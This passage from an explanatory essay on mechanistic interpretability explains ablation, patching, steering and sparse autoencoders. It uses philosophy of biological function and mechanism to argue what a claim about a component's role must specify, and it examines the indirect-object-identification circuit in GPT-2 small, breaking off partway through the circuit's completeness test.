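# What ablation and steering show about the role of a model component and the identity of a feature

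## What are components, features, ablation and steering?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers pick a part of the network, hypothesize what it does, and test the hypothesis by interfering with that part while the network runs. Much of this work concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and predict what comes next.

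In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) labelled a few parts of a small language model, GPT-2 small, "name movers" because, they argued, those parts copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence to the place where the model needs it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a unit for Google's Gemma 2 2B that they say detects names the model does not recognise. It tends to respond to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men".

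For these claims to be true, the name mover would have to pick up which name it attends to and carry that information to another place, where a later part of the model uses it as a name. The activity of the unknown-entity unit would have to track unfamiliarity itself, rather than something like odd spelling, and the rest of the model would have to respond to it accordingly. An experiment that changes a part and records what happens to the output supports a narrower *effect claim*, that this change to this part alone alters this behaviour on these inputs. Calling the part a "name mover" is a *role claim*, which specifies the operation the part performs and what that operation contributes to.

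### The parts of a transformer

Both models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each vector has 768 numbers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens to these vectors in terms that later work has largely kept. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h is the residual stream, then, roughly,

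h (after the layer) = h + attention(h) + MLP(h)

The formula omits a rescaling step, and in GPT-2 the MLP block works on the stream after attention has added to it. Reading from the stream means multiplying it by a matrix, and writing to it means adding a vector. The stream does no processing of its own, so by the last layer it is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. It therefore makes sense to ask what would happen without one particular contribution.

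A *component* is any part that a researcher can intervene on, from a single neuron to a whole layer. *Attention heads* are the components that move information between positions. At position i, a head gives each token j up to that point a weight A(i, j), with the weights summing to one, and then adds

W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · h_j

to the stream at i. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the weights A settle where the head looks, while the matrices W_V and W_O settle what it carries over from there. To call a head a name mover is therefore to say two things at once, that A falls on a name and that the matrices pass the name along. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve to a layer.

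The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The GPT-2 small architecture has 3,072 neurons per layer.

### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities.

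Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their main measure was the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because other words can follow too.

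The logit difference is easier to interpret than the probability because contributions to it roughly add up, as contributions to the residual stream do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them. However, when a model strongly favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

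### Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them less natural units to interpret than early work assumed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and notes that attention heads have the same problem. The case for interpreting single coordinates of the residual stream is weaker still, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates.

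So researchers look for *directions*, which are vectors in the space of activations. The inner product of a direction v with h measures how strongly h points along v. A *feature* is a direction, or a small subspace, that someone proposes as a unit of meaning.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks exploit this. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the arithmetic. If the stream is a sum of unit-length feature directions w_j, each multiplied by its strength x_j, then reading along w_i gives

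x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) · x_j, summed over the other features j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. If only a few features are active at a time, most of the x_j are zero and the interference stays small. A neuron can then respond to several features without any of them being represented by that neuron alone.

The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a tool for recovering such directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs of this form:

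a = JumpReLU(h · W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a · W_dec + b_dec

The first line encodes the activation h as a much longer list of numbers, a. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second line decodes a into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in a. Each entry of a is called a *latent*. It has an activation that changes from token to token and a fixed direction d, which is its row of W_dec. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown entity" unit is a latent.

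Sharkey and colleagues explain that people say "latent" partly because "feature" already has too many meanings. The separate word is worth keeping because a latent is part of the SAE, while a feature is supposedly part of the model, and the two may not match. Zhao notes that two features that always occur together in the training data can't be reliably distinguished by reconstruction alone. The SAE's reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced real activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, which reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

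### Reading out and intervening

*Probing* is the simplest way to find out what information an activation contains. A researcher trains a classifier to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a name is familiar. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. But probing doesn't change the model's computation, and, as Zhao says, a probe can detect a concept that the model never uses. Observing that an SAE latent is active on certain words has the same limitation.

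Interventions change the computation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write their effect in a general form. Let m be the measure, x the input, c the component, h_c its normal activation and h′ the replacement:

effect = m(x) − m(x, with h_c set to h′)

*Ablation* means choosing h′ so as to remove the component's contribution. This is harder than it sounds, because there is no value that means "absent". The usual options are

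- zero ablation: h′ = 0
- mean ablation: h′ = the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs
- resample ablation: h′ = the component's activation on some other input

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference inputs and removes what varies, so the choice of inputs matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their original sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats all three kinds of ablation as points on one scale, from the component's normal value to its value on a contrasting input.

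For an SAE latent, the researcher changes only the latent's share of the stream:

h ← h + (a′ − a) · d

where a is the latent's current activation and a′ is zero or a mean. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses edits of this kind, which leave in place the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Otherwise the result would mix the effect of losing the latent with the effect of a bad approximation.

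*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model, the source, into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher saves an activation while the model processes "The Louvre is in" and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching would locate information about language instead. Patching does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, however much they contribute to the answer.

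Patching has two directions. *Noising* puts an activation from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the relevant information, into a clean run and asks what breaks. It is the same operation as resample ablation. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and asks what recovers. Researchers often report the recovery as a fraction:

(m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

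If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one, and 2 after patching, the patch has recovered 6/8, or 75%, of the gap. The fraction exceeds one if patching raises the logit difference above 4, and is negative if patching lowers it below −4.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

h ← h + α · v

The direction v may be an SAE latent's d, or the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) calls the values a feature takes on ordinary inputs its natural range. Because the experimenter picks α, steering can push a feature outside this range, whereas a patched-in value has occurred on some real input.

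### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Papers often summarise such experiments by calling a component necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In Heimersheim and Nanda's usage, a component is *necessary* if noising it breaks the behaviour and *sufficient* if denoising it restores the behaviour. Both words are weaker here than in everyday speech, because they apply only relative to an intervention, a set of inputs and a measure. In particular, "sufficient" does not mean that the component could produce the behaviour alone. In a made-up circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", but only because that activation comes from the clean run, in which the head copied "Nobel".

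Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used a stricter test of sufficiency on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. He kept a set of components at the position of the prediction, set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero, and checked whether the model still produced the same token. At the median, eight components out of 46,080 were enough to preserve the prediction, while changing it required removing the thirteen largest contributors together. Eight random components were never enough in 115 predictions. The model still processed the rest of the sentence normally, so the eight were enough at one position, given everything the model had computed elsewhere. Switching between zero, mean and resample ablation barely changed the removal results, but Oskin reports that it matters a great deal when only a few components are kept.

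A toy case shows how far apart the two notions can come. Let

output = max(a, b)

and suppose that a and b are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one. Set a to 0 in the clean run, and the output is max(0, 1) = 1, as before. The same holds for b, so neither is necessary. Now start from the corrupted run, where the output is 0, and restore a alone. The output becomes 1, and restoring b alone would have done the same. Each part is sufficient and neither is necessary, although the output depends on nothing else and removing both brings it to 0.

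If min replaces max, each part is necessary and neither is sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes this case as an AND gate and finds that denoising one part at a time can miss it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines noising and denoising for this reason.

The test results for max(a, b) also depend on the input, the replacement value and how the output is measured. If a = 1 and b = 0, a becomes necessary. If both are 1 and ablation replaces a with a resampled value of 2, the output rises to 2. If a = 1 and b = 0.8, setting a to 0 lowers the output by 0.2. A graded measure detects that change, but a test of whether the output exceeds 0.5 does not.

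Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Oskin ran his search for a sufficient set twice on the same predictions, from different starting points. Where both searches succeeded, about half of the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none.

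## What does a claim about a component's role have to specify?

A computer needs both its power supply and the circuit that carries the one from column to column in order to add numbers. The power supply does no adding, whereas the circuit takes in digits and outputs a digit that depends on them. An experimenter who removed parts one at a time, and checked only whether the sums were still correct, could not distinguish the two parts.

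Language models may contain something similar. Wang and colleagues suspected that later parts of the model use a component's average output as a constant. If they do, setting that component to zero could disrupt the model's choice of a name even though the component's output had nothing to do with names.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers often infer roles from ablation, patching and steering. They argue that the field seeks what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation, an account of how a phenomenon arises from the organised interactions of parts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply the matching notion of cause to language models, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. By that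 standard, the power supply is a cause of the sum. Having a role must therefore involve more than being a cause, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what else it requires.

### Functions as contributions to a capacity

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists call only the pumping its function. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that a part's function is whatever the part is necessary for. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, replied with the example of his own left kidney. Its function is to remove waste from his blood, but his right kidney could do this alone, so the left one isn't necessary and would have no function on Nagel's account. Worse, if scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, everything they said about the organ's function would have been false.

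The kidneys work like max(a, b), where removing either input changes nothing. So if Cummins is right, a component can have a role even when ablating it has no effect, and the power supply example shows that a large effect is not enough to establish a role.

Cummins also rejects the looser idea that a function is any effect that contributes to some condition of the whole. Such contributions are too easy to find. The appendix, for example, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Restricting the condition to health doesn't help much. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not its function.

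His own proposal starts from something the whole system can do. On an assembly line, the line's capacity to make the product comes from simpler capacities of the workers and machines, exercised in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that explains how the line makes the product. In general, a part x functions as a φ-er in a system s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, when

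- x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
- A adequately explains s's capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to x's capacity to φ.

Here φ and ψ stand for activities, such as pumping blood and delivering oxygen. The definition makes every function relative to a capacity and to an analysis of that capacity. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another. Cummins allows that even the heart could function as a noise-maker in an analysis of some psychological disposition that depended on hearing it.

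The power supply, then, has a function in an analysis of how the computer keeps running, but an analysis of addition into summing digits and carrying has no step for it. Cummins mentions a similar doubt about glial cells, which are part of the brain but may be only auxiliary to the nervous system. To settle it, we would need to know whether their capacities figure in an analysis of what the nervous system does, such as responding to stimuli and coordinating movement.

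An analysis can satisfy the definition and still be worthless. For example, each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds add up to a "circulatory noise", and the heartbeat explains why the noise throbs. This is true, but it only explains a noise in terms of smaller noises. Cummins thinks an analysis is more interesting the more the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and the more the explanation relies on how the parts are organised. He admits that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree.

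Some role claims about language models have trouble meeting this standard. "This head promotes the correct name" explains the model's preference for the correct name by a smaller preference for the same name, much like the example of circulatory noise. "This head copies the name it attends to" does better, because copying is simpler than choosing the right name and is a different kind of task. The analysis then has to identify what else in the model directs the head's attention.

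### Roles within mechanisms

Cummins left the word "organised" largely unexplained. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, explained it by restricting the systems to mechanisms, which are collections of entities and activities that together produce a regular change from some starting conditions to some end. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin, or swapping one portion of it for another, doesn't change its volume, whereas a heart can't be swapped for a kidney. In a mechanism, it matters which parts act on which others, where, when and how much, and describing a part's role means describing its place in that arrangement.

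Some of the evidence for a part's role can come from how the parts are arranged. A part has to be in the right place at the right time and able to interact with the parts it supposedly works with. In a transformer, these constraints are strict and easy to check. A head in layer 10 cannot affect a head in layer 9 during the same forward pass, and a head cannot read information from a later token. A role claim that requires either can be ruled out without an ablation.

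Craver distinguishes three ways of describing what a part does. An *isolated* description mentions only the part and what crosses its boundary, as in "the heart contracts". A *contextual* description also mentions things outside the part, as in "the heart expels blood", "pumps it around the body" or "distributes oxygen". A *constitutive* description covers what is inside the part, such as the muscle fibres whose contractions make up the heartbeat. Someone can know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do for an engine, or the reverse. For Craver, a complete account of a role includes both the isolated activity and its place in the larger mechanism.

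An isolated description of an attention head would give the rule that links what the head reads to the vector it writes. A contextual description would add which later parts use that vector and what for, and a constitutive description would describe the matrices that compute it. An ablation that lowers the logit difference gives part of the contextual description. It shows that the choice of a name depends on the head somehow, but it doesn't show what rule the head follows.

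### Is the part a constituent at all?

Before asking what role a part has in a mechanism, one might want to know whether it belongs to the mechanism. In his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test that philosophers call *mutual manipulability*. Take a system S that does ψ and a part X of S that does φ. The evidence is sufficient to count X's φ-ing as a constituent of S's ψ-ing if

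1. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and
2. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

If neither holds, the part is irrelevant. If only one holds, the test leaves the question open.

Ablation addresses the first condition. To test the second, a researcher would give the model a sentence with two names, which engages the behaviour, and record whether the head's activity changes. An idealised power supply that delivers the same current whatever the computer is working on meets the first condition but not the second. So ablation provides only half of the evidence that Craver's original test requires for constituency.

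*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) attacked the other half of Craver's test. Craver took his notion of manipulation from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward requires that a proper intervention on one thing, made to test its effect on another, affect the second only through the first. The paper's example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The folding consists of events in cells at the base of the leaves, which release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Touching the plant is supposed to be an intervention on the whole. But the folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes too, and the folding does not *cause* the events that make it up, so the touch must affect the cells by a separate path. Because it changes both things at once, the touch is "fat-handed" and isn't a proper intervention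 on the folding with respect to the cells. The same is true of any other way of making the leaves fold. Read strictly, Craver's test would imply that nothing is ever a constituent of anything.

Loosening Woodward's definition keeps the test from being absurd, but it also makes the test's results weaker evidence of constitution. If the touch acts on the leaf and the cells separately, that alone explains why they change together. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add the requirement that every known way of changing the whole must also change at least one of the proposed parts. If researchers repeatedly try and fail to find a way to fold the leaves without changing any of those parts, constitution becomes the best explanation. This support is inductive, so a single new experiment could overturn it.

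The objection has some force for language models, because researchers engage a behaviour by changing the prompt, and a prompt affects activations throughout the network. We would expect a head's activity to change when two names appear, whether or not the head helps to choose between them. The objection doesn't undermine ablation as evidence that the behaviour depends on a part, since researchers can intervene on a part without directly intervening on the whole. On this view, to show that the part is a constituent of the behaviour, a researcher would also have to look for ways of changing the model's choice of name that bypass the proposed circuit. That requirement applies to the parts as a set, so meeting it would add little about any one head.

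Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied in 2021 by redescribing the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone taps its head. Nobody has to intervene on "the backing up" as such. The experimenter taps the head, which is the input, and looks at a neuron and at the worm's movement, which is the output. A neuron belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two, and four results together are enough to establish this:

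- Blocking the neuron's activity during a tap prevents or alters the movement.
- Stimulating the neuron produces the movement.
- The neuron becomes active when a tap produces the movement.
- The activity in all these experiments is of the same kind and falls within overlapping ranges.

The last condition rules out some tempting mistakes. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter stimulates it with a steady 80 pulses a second. Both "activate" the neuron, but they may be different activities with different effects. Or suppose the experimenter stimulates the neuron so hard that it dies. A tap makes the neuron fire faster, and fast enough firing kills it, but tapping the worm cannot kill the neuron.

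In a language model, the corresponding evidence would be an ablation during the prompt, a test showing that a push on the component produces the behaviour, a recording from an ordinary run, and a check that the push stayed within the component's natural range. Failing the ablation test doesn't rule a component out, because Craver and colleagues offer the four results as sufficient but not necessary. A kidney, like any other redundant part, still fails the blocking experiment. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, fails the stimulation experiment instead. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, as one of the stable structures that every mechanism needs.

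Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think this concedes too much. Craver's book had used failures of the test to exclude things from mechanisms. For example, blood flow in the brain changes when people perform mental tasks, but the book used such a failure to deny that these changes are part of how people perform them. If passing the test is merely sufficient for being part of a mechanism, failing it cannot exclude anything. Baumgartner and Casini also object that constitution has turned into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm changes the input to its behaviour, but changing the behaviour itself, the way inputs lead to outputs, would take something like rewiring the worm's brain.

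The complaint about causation seems less pressing for interpretability, where knowing that a head lies on the causal path from prompt to answer would already be useful. The loss of exclusion is more serious, because anyone who leaves a head out of a circuit because ablating it did nothing relies on the kind of inference that the 2021 version no longer supports.

In every version, these experiments test only whether a part belongs. A head that copies a name and a head that amplifies whatever the model already favours could both pass all four, since both can lie between the prompt and the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction for explanations of whole models. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that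 its intermediate steps match the model's own. Two explanations can therefore give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the gap between relevance and role one step in a longer argument. Their paper compares interpretability with neuroscience and sets out five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement, which they number zero:

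- **0. Measurement.** What an experiment finds depends partly on how it measures. Results of activation patching, for instance, vary with the way the researcher corrupts the prompt and with the metric.
- **1. The object of explanation is a hypothesis.** The neuron, head or feature that a method picks out may not be the level at which the computation is organised. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.
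- **2. Information can be present without being in use.** Visual categories are decodable from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.
- **3. Causal relevance is not causal role.** An intervention can show that a behaviour depends on a component and still fit several accounts of what the component does.
- **4. Roles are not yet an organisation.** Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on one another.
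- **5. Look for what stays the same, then return to the first question.** Circuit-level algorithms can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry them out change, which suggests that the algorithm may be the better unit.

Their main case for the third principle is the zebra finch. When researchers temporarily silence a song region in the bird's brain, singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Someone who knew only about the silencing would probably conclude that the region produces an essential part of the song, while someone who examined the lesioned birds after their recovery would conclude that the song can do without it. Each has a well-supported claim about the effect of one intervention at one time. Hu and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that sudden silencing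 also disrupts the circuits downstream, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

The recovery alone would not prove this. The region may never have performed the operation, and the downstream circuits may have just needed time to adjust to losing their usual input from it. Or the region may have performed the operation, and other tissue took over. Choosing between these explanations requires a hypothesis about what the region computes and evidence about what the downstream circuits were doing before and after.

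An ablation in a language model resembles the silencing more than the lesion, because the weights stay fixed and the rest of the network cannot relearn. The closest equivalent to the lesion would be to delete a head and continue training. Hu and colleagues point to a faster response, self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated head within the same run. In either case, the change in the output reflects both the component and the rest of the system's reaction to its loss.

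They recommend stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and using it to predict the place and timing of an intervention's effect, the particular changes it should cause in later parts of the system, and what it should leave more or less unchanged. They illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area in each half of its brain holds preparatory activity. Each half might maintain this activity alone, both might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its course, but after they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and that an intact side can restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown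 where the recovery came from.

### Writing a role down

These arguments determine most of what a role claim has to contain. It has to name a capacity of the whole system, because for Cummins a part has a function only relative to such a capacity. It has to give the component's operation as a rule from inputs to outputs, so that it yields predictions for untried inputs, and identify which later part uses the output. The operation and its use correspond to Craver's isolated and contextual descriptions, respectively. The claim also has to define the component carefully, since Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and a claim about a whole head may not hold for a direction within its output. It should include the conditions, because results depend on the inputs, the measurement and the structures assumed in the experiment. Finally, it should name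 the rival roles that the evidence excludes, so that readers can tell whether the experiments supported this particular operation or only that the component performs some operation.

Here is the specification for an invented head H in an invented model that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Field | Entry for H |
|---|---|
| Component | Head H in layer 10 of 12: its whole output at the last position |
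| Capacity | Completing a two-name sentence with the name that occurs only once |
| Operation | Attend to the name that occurs once; add 1.5 to that name's logit, whichever name the stream already favours |
| Reader | The final conversion of the stream into logits |
| Conditions | Two different names, one of them repeated; no other component altered |
| Rival excluded | H raises confidence in whichever name is already ahead |

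To see what excluding the rival would take, let d be the lead that "Mary" already has over "John" in the stream just before H, measured in logits, and let c be what H adds to that lead. The two roles then correspond to different rules:

copying: c = 1.5

boosting: c = 0.75 · d

Suppose d is about 2 on the sentences the researcher has tried. Both rules then give c = 1.5. Under either rule, ablating H removes 1.5, patching H's normal output into a corrupted run adds 1.5, and steering with more of that output favours "Mary". These experiments cannot distinguish the two roles, however often the researcher repeats them.

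The rules make different predictions if the lead changes while the names stay the same. The researcher shifts the stream at the last position, just before H, along the direction that separates the two names' logits, until "John" leads by 2, so d = −2. If H copies, it should still add 1.5 in favour of "Mary", but if it boosts, c should become −1.5, in favour of "John". The predictions differ in the sign of c, so the test doesn't depend on exact numbers, although some ordinary prompt should produce a lead of −2.

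A result of −1.5 would call for a further test, because H's attention may have moved. The researcher can repeat the shift while holding H's attention weights at their normal values. If c returns to +1.5, H copies the name it attends to, but which name it attends to depends on which one is ahead, so the operation in the table is only partly right. If c stays negative, the change must come through what H reads from the last position itself, where H amplifies the lead directly.

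## How are roles assigned to the parts of a circuit?

The best-known attempt to specify roles for real attention heads is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. They call their task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a simple procedure finds the answer:

1. List the names so far: Mary, John, John.
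2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They call these heads and their connections a *circuit*, meaning the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. The circuit has three main classes of head:

- *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down where it was.
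- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) work at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and pass on information that keeps later heads from attending to "John".
- *Name movers* also work at "to". They attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these classes in reverse order, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly and then looking for the heads that influence those.

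### Name movers

If ablating a head lowers the logit difference, the head may have written the name itself, or it may have supplied something that a later head needed. *Path patching* separates these possibilities by changing what a head sends to one chosen receiver. It needs a second sentence, in this case one with three unrelated names, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
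2. Run the original sentence again, giving the head its output from the second sentence and holding every other head at its original output. The MLP blocks can still respond. Record what would reach the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

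Unlike an ablation, this path-patching result also shows where the heads' output is used. The three heads affect the choice of name without going through any other head. But path patching doesn't show where a head gets the name, so a head that strengthened whichever name was already ahead would give the same result.

On average, the three heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that the heads copy the name from where it occurs in the sentence. But attention alone doesn't imply copying, because heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the correct name and lower its logit.

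Wang and colleagues used the weights to find out what the heads do with a name. They took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. They then counted how often the same name was among the five highest logits. The three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. The two heads that have the opposite effect scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed, while the average head scored 12%.

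The copying test adds a rule for the head's operation, which is that it raises the logit of whichever name goes in. An ablation on IOI sentences can't establish this, because a head that only wrote "some woman's name" could also favour "Mary" over "John". The test's weakness is that it uses the stream from the start of the model. By layer 9, earlier layers have added much more to the stream at "Mary", and the head reads all of it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) gives some idea of how much this can matter. For the heads of one larger model, a weight-based score for suppressing names correlated at 0.99 with the heads' outputs for names without context, but only at 0.72 with context.

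### S-inhibition heads

The copying rule would work just as well on "John", so something else has to direct the name movers to "Mary". A head sets its attention by comparing a *query*, computed at the position it writes to, with a *key* at each position it can read from. It then carries over the *value* from the positions it attends to. Wang and colleagues used path patching again, with the name movers' queries as the receiver, and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

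That explains the label "S-inhibition", but the label describes an effect on other heads and leaves open what these heads write. They might pass on the name "John", or they might pass on the position of the first "John". To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both pieces of information had changed, and patched them into the original. The logit differences were:

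| Name in the signal | Position of the first "John" | Position of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The columns give the position that the signal points to. Changing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. So the heads pass on both kinds of information, and the position matters more than twice as much as the name.

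This is much better evidence for a role than a drop after ablation, because it shows how the result depends on the *content* of the heads' output. Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly how the heads encode the position. They also say they don't understand what directs the heads' own attention, which averaged 0.51 on the second "John" across the four heads.

### Duplicate-token heads and induction heads

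The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so an earlier head must have brought that information forward. Path patching to their values found four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first and are called duplicate-token heads.

The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". This is typical of *induction heads*, which earlier work had found in other models. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to come next. It relies on a *previous-token head*, which has already recorded at B that the word before it was A. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. But in the IOI sentence, predicting "went" after the second "John" would not help. Wang and colleagues think the S-inhibition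 heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", but they didn't work out how. If they are right, the same head has one function in an analysis of repeating text and another in an analysis of choosing names, as Cummins's definition allows.

The evidence that these four heads supply the position comes from patching. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name is in a different position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend strongly to earlier occurrences of a token in random sequences, so their attention pattern isn't specific to names.

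Wang and colleagues did not run an equivalent of the copying test on the duplicate-token heads. They say they would have liked to check in the weights that these heads match identical tokens and copy position information, but ran out of time. The name "duplicate-token head" therefore rests on weaker evidence than "name mover", although both appear in the same diagram with nothing to mark the difference.

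### Testing the whole set

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and mean ablation removes everything else, and let F(M) be the figure for the full model M. They used three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
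- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should still agree after losing the same heads. For every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where "\ K" means "without K". It was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
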